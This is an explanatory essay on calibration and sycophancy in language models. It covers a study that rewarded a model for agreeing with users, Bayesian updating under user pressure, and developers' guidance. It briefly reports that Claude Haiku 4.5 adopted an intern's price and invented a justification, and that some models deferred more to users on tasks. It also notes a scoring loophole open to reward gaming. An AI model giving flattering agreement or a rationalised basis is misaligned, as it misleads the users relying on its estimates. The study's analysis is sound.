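| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Largest error in any bin |
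|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.199 |
| Correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.213 |
| Reward for agreement | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.223 |

The errors increase down the table, but the differences in ECE could easily be due to chance, including the one between the two trained versions (p = 0.41). Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference of 0.006 would take roughly 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 1,000.

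The training may also have failed to produce much agreement. The main evidence that it changed the model is a rise in the training loss, which doesn't show how often the model agreed with wrong answers. The scoring rule also counted any reply that contained the wrong answer as agreement unless the reply used one of nine listed expressions, such as "wrong" or "actually". A reply that named Reeves only to rule him out could therefore earn the full reward if it used none of them.

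Sahoo recalibrated all three versions by fitting 20 parameters to 200 of the questions, then tested them on the other 800. The ECE fell to 0.060 for the untrained model, 0.037 for the one that learned correct answers and 0.042 for the one that learned to agree. Sahoo attributes the difference between 0.042 and 0.037 to an effect of the agreement training that recalibration couldn't remove. But the untrained model had a higher ECE than either, so the figures don't support that interpretation.

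As a remedy, Sahoo suggests adding a penalty to the training reward equal to the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome. But if the model is right 70% of the time, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would make it overconfident. Squaring the difference would avoid this because the squared penalty is a strictly proper score, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. In this example, the expected penalty would be 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

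### Four ways to reply

A sound estimate doesn't determine what a model should write when a user asks for a particular number. For example, the model's baseline might be 40% when the user writes, "Just say 90%."

| Reply | Sample wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own number, with the basis | "About 40%. Two of every five similar bills have passed, and I know of nothing that sets this one apart." | The figure may look firmer than its basis |
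| A range | "Somewhere between 30% and 50%." | The reader can't tell what the limits mean |
| The user's number as an assumption | "I'd put it at 40%, but I'll use 90% in the memo and label it as your assumption." | The label may disappear when someone copies the memo |
| No number | "I can't give a meaningful probability for this." | The user's 90% is the only figure left |

The first reply is the best default. It answers the question, and a reader who knows that similar bills pass more often can see where to disagree. But the stated basis has to be the one the model actually used, because a model can write a plausible reason for any figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this when it adopted an intern's price and justified it with facts it had already read.

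A range is useful if the reply explains what it means. "Between 30% and 50%" could mean that repeated answers fall in that range, that different sets of similar bills give those rates, or that the model's estimate would probably stay within those limits after it read the news. A range is also harder to score, because the Brier score needs one number. Giving a central figure as well solves this. A very wide range, such as 10% to 90%, is consistent with almost anyone's estimate, so the model can use it to avoid disagreement.

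Using the user's number as an assumption suits planning, where people often need to know what follows if something is true. It can also show that the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Suppose preparing for the bill costs $10,000 and saves $50,000 if it passes. Preparing is then worthwhile at any probability above 20%, with an expected gain of $10,000 at 40% and $35,000 at 90%. The reply should still give the model's own figure, or a later reader may mistake the assumption for a forecast.

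A model is right to decline to give a number when the question has no clear meaning, such as the chance that a bill will "succeed" when nobody has defined success. Asking what the user means is usually better than only declining. If the question is clear but the model knows little, declining leaves the user unable to tell whether the model has a weak estimate or none.

### From a demand to real evidence

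When the user in the same case first demands 90%, the model should answer that its estimate is about 40%, explain that this is based on the pass rate of similar bills, and offer to use 90% as a labelled assumption. If the user then repeats the demand, the estimate should stay at about 40% because nothing about the bill has changed, and the model can ask whether the user knows something that would raise it.

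The user then writes that the committee chair, who had opposed the bill, announced her support this morning. This is evidence that the bill will pass. Suppose a leading opponent changes sides in 60% of cases where such a bill passes and 15% of cases where it fails. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so the odds of passage rise from 2/3 to 8/3, and the probability rises from 40% to 73%.

If the model can't check the announcement but thinks there is a 90% chance that the report is accurate, it should average over both possibilities. Without the announcement, the ratio would be 0.40/0.85 and the probability would be 24%. The average is 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 24%, or about 68%. The model could reply, "If the report is right, my estimate changes to 73%. I can't confirm it, so I'd say a little under 70% for now."

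The user asks whether that is close enough to call it 90%. The model can say no and explain that, even with the announcement confirmed, going from 73% to 90% would take further independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. A second newspaper report of the same announcement would help confirm it and could move the estimate from 68% toward 73%, but no further. A promise of support from another member who had opposed the bill might justify an estimate above 73%.

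A developer can test for this behaviour by running the conversation again with a user who demands 10% and then gives the same news. Both users should get about 68%. If the original user gets 85% and the new one gets 55%, their demands are still affecting the answers, even if each reply explains the evidence sensibly.

### What developers ask of their models

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rank outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same order for a true claim: a stated probability of 100% scores 0, 70% scores 0.09, 50% scores 0.25, 30% scores 0.49 and 0% scores 1. The ranking therefore favours directness when the model is likely to be right, and doesn't support routine hedging.

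The Model Spec's guidance on sycophancy says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge why a user holds a view, but it shouldn't change its position just to agree. Under this rule, the model can move to 68% after the chair's announcement but shouldn't move to 90% just because the user asks for it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats calibration as part of honesty. Under it, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats deliberate vagueness to placate someone as a failure of honesty, which counts against giving a range chosen only to include the user's number. The constitution distinguishes sincere claims from text that both sides know isn't the model's own view, such as a persuasive essay, so a memo that labels 90% as the user's assumption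 is acceptable.

The models don't fully meet the aims stated in these documents. On the Pander Score, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both deferred more when the user assigned a task than when the user asked a question.

### Does a precise number inform or mislead?

Suppose a model knows almost nothing about a bill except how often similar ones pass. Those who favour answering "40%" anyway can argue that words are vaguer but no more honest. "It might pass" could mean 20% to one reader and 60% to another, and nobody can score it afterwards. Vague wording loses the most information about rare events. A 1% and a 10% chance of the same harm may both sound "unlikely", although the expected loss is ten times as large at 10%. If the model shifts its answer to agree with a user, the shift is also easier to spot in a number than in hedged wording.

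The case against giving a specific number is that readers take precision as a sign of knowledge. "41%" looks calculated, even if the model would have given anything from 35% to 50% in fresh conversations. Someone can also copy the figure into a report without its caveats. The figure also becomes an anchor for the reader. Tversky and Kahneman's participants moved their estimates toward a number they had watched a wheel land on, so a reader may well move toward one from a model that sounds informed, even with a warning attached.

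A single probability also leaves out how easily it could change. Reading about a fair coin's past flips won't change a 50% estimate that it will land heads, but one news article could move a 50% estimate that an unfamiliar bill will pass to 20% or 80%. A reader deciding whether to act now or wait for more information needs to know how much that information could change the estimate.

For most forecasts, it's better for the model to give a number, rounded to the precision the evidence supports, and say what it's based on and how easily it could change. This takes only a sentence, such as "About 40%, mostly from how often similar bills pass, and one good news report could change it a lot." The argument for a number is weaker when the model has no similar cases to count and its answer depends heavily on the wording, as it may when someone asks whether the model is conscious. A single figure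 would then hide most of what the model could usefully report, so it's more informative to give answers under two or three definitions and show how much they differ.
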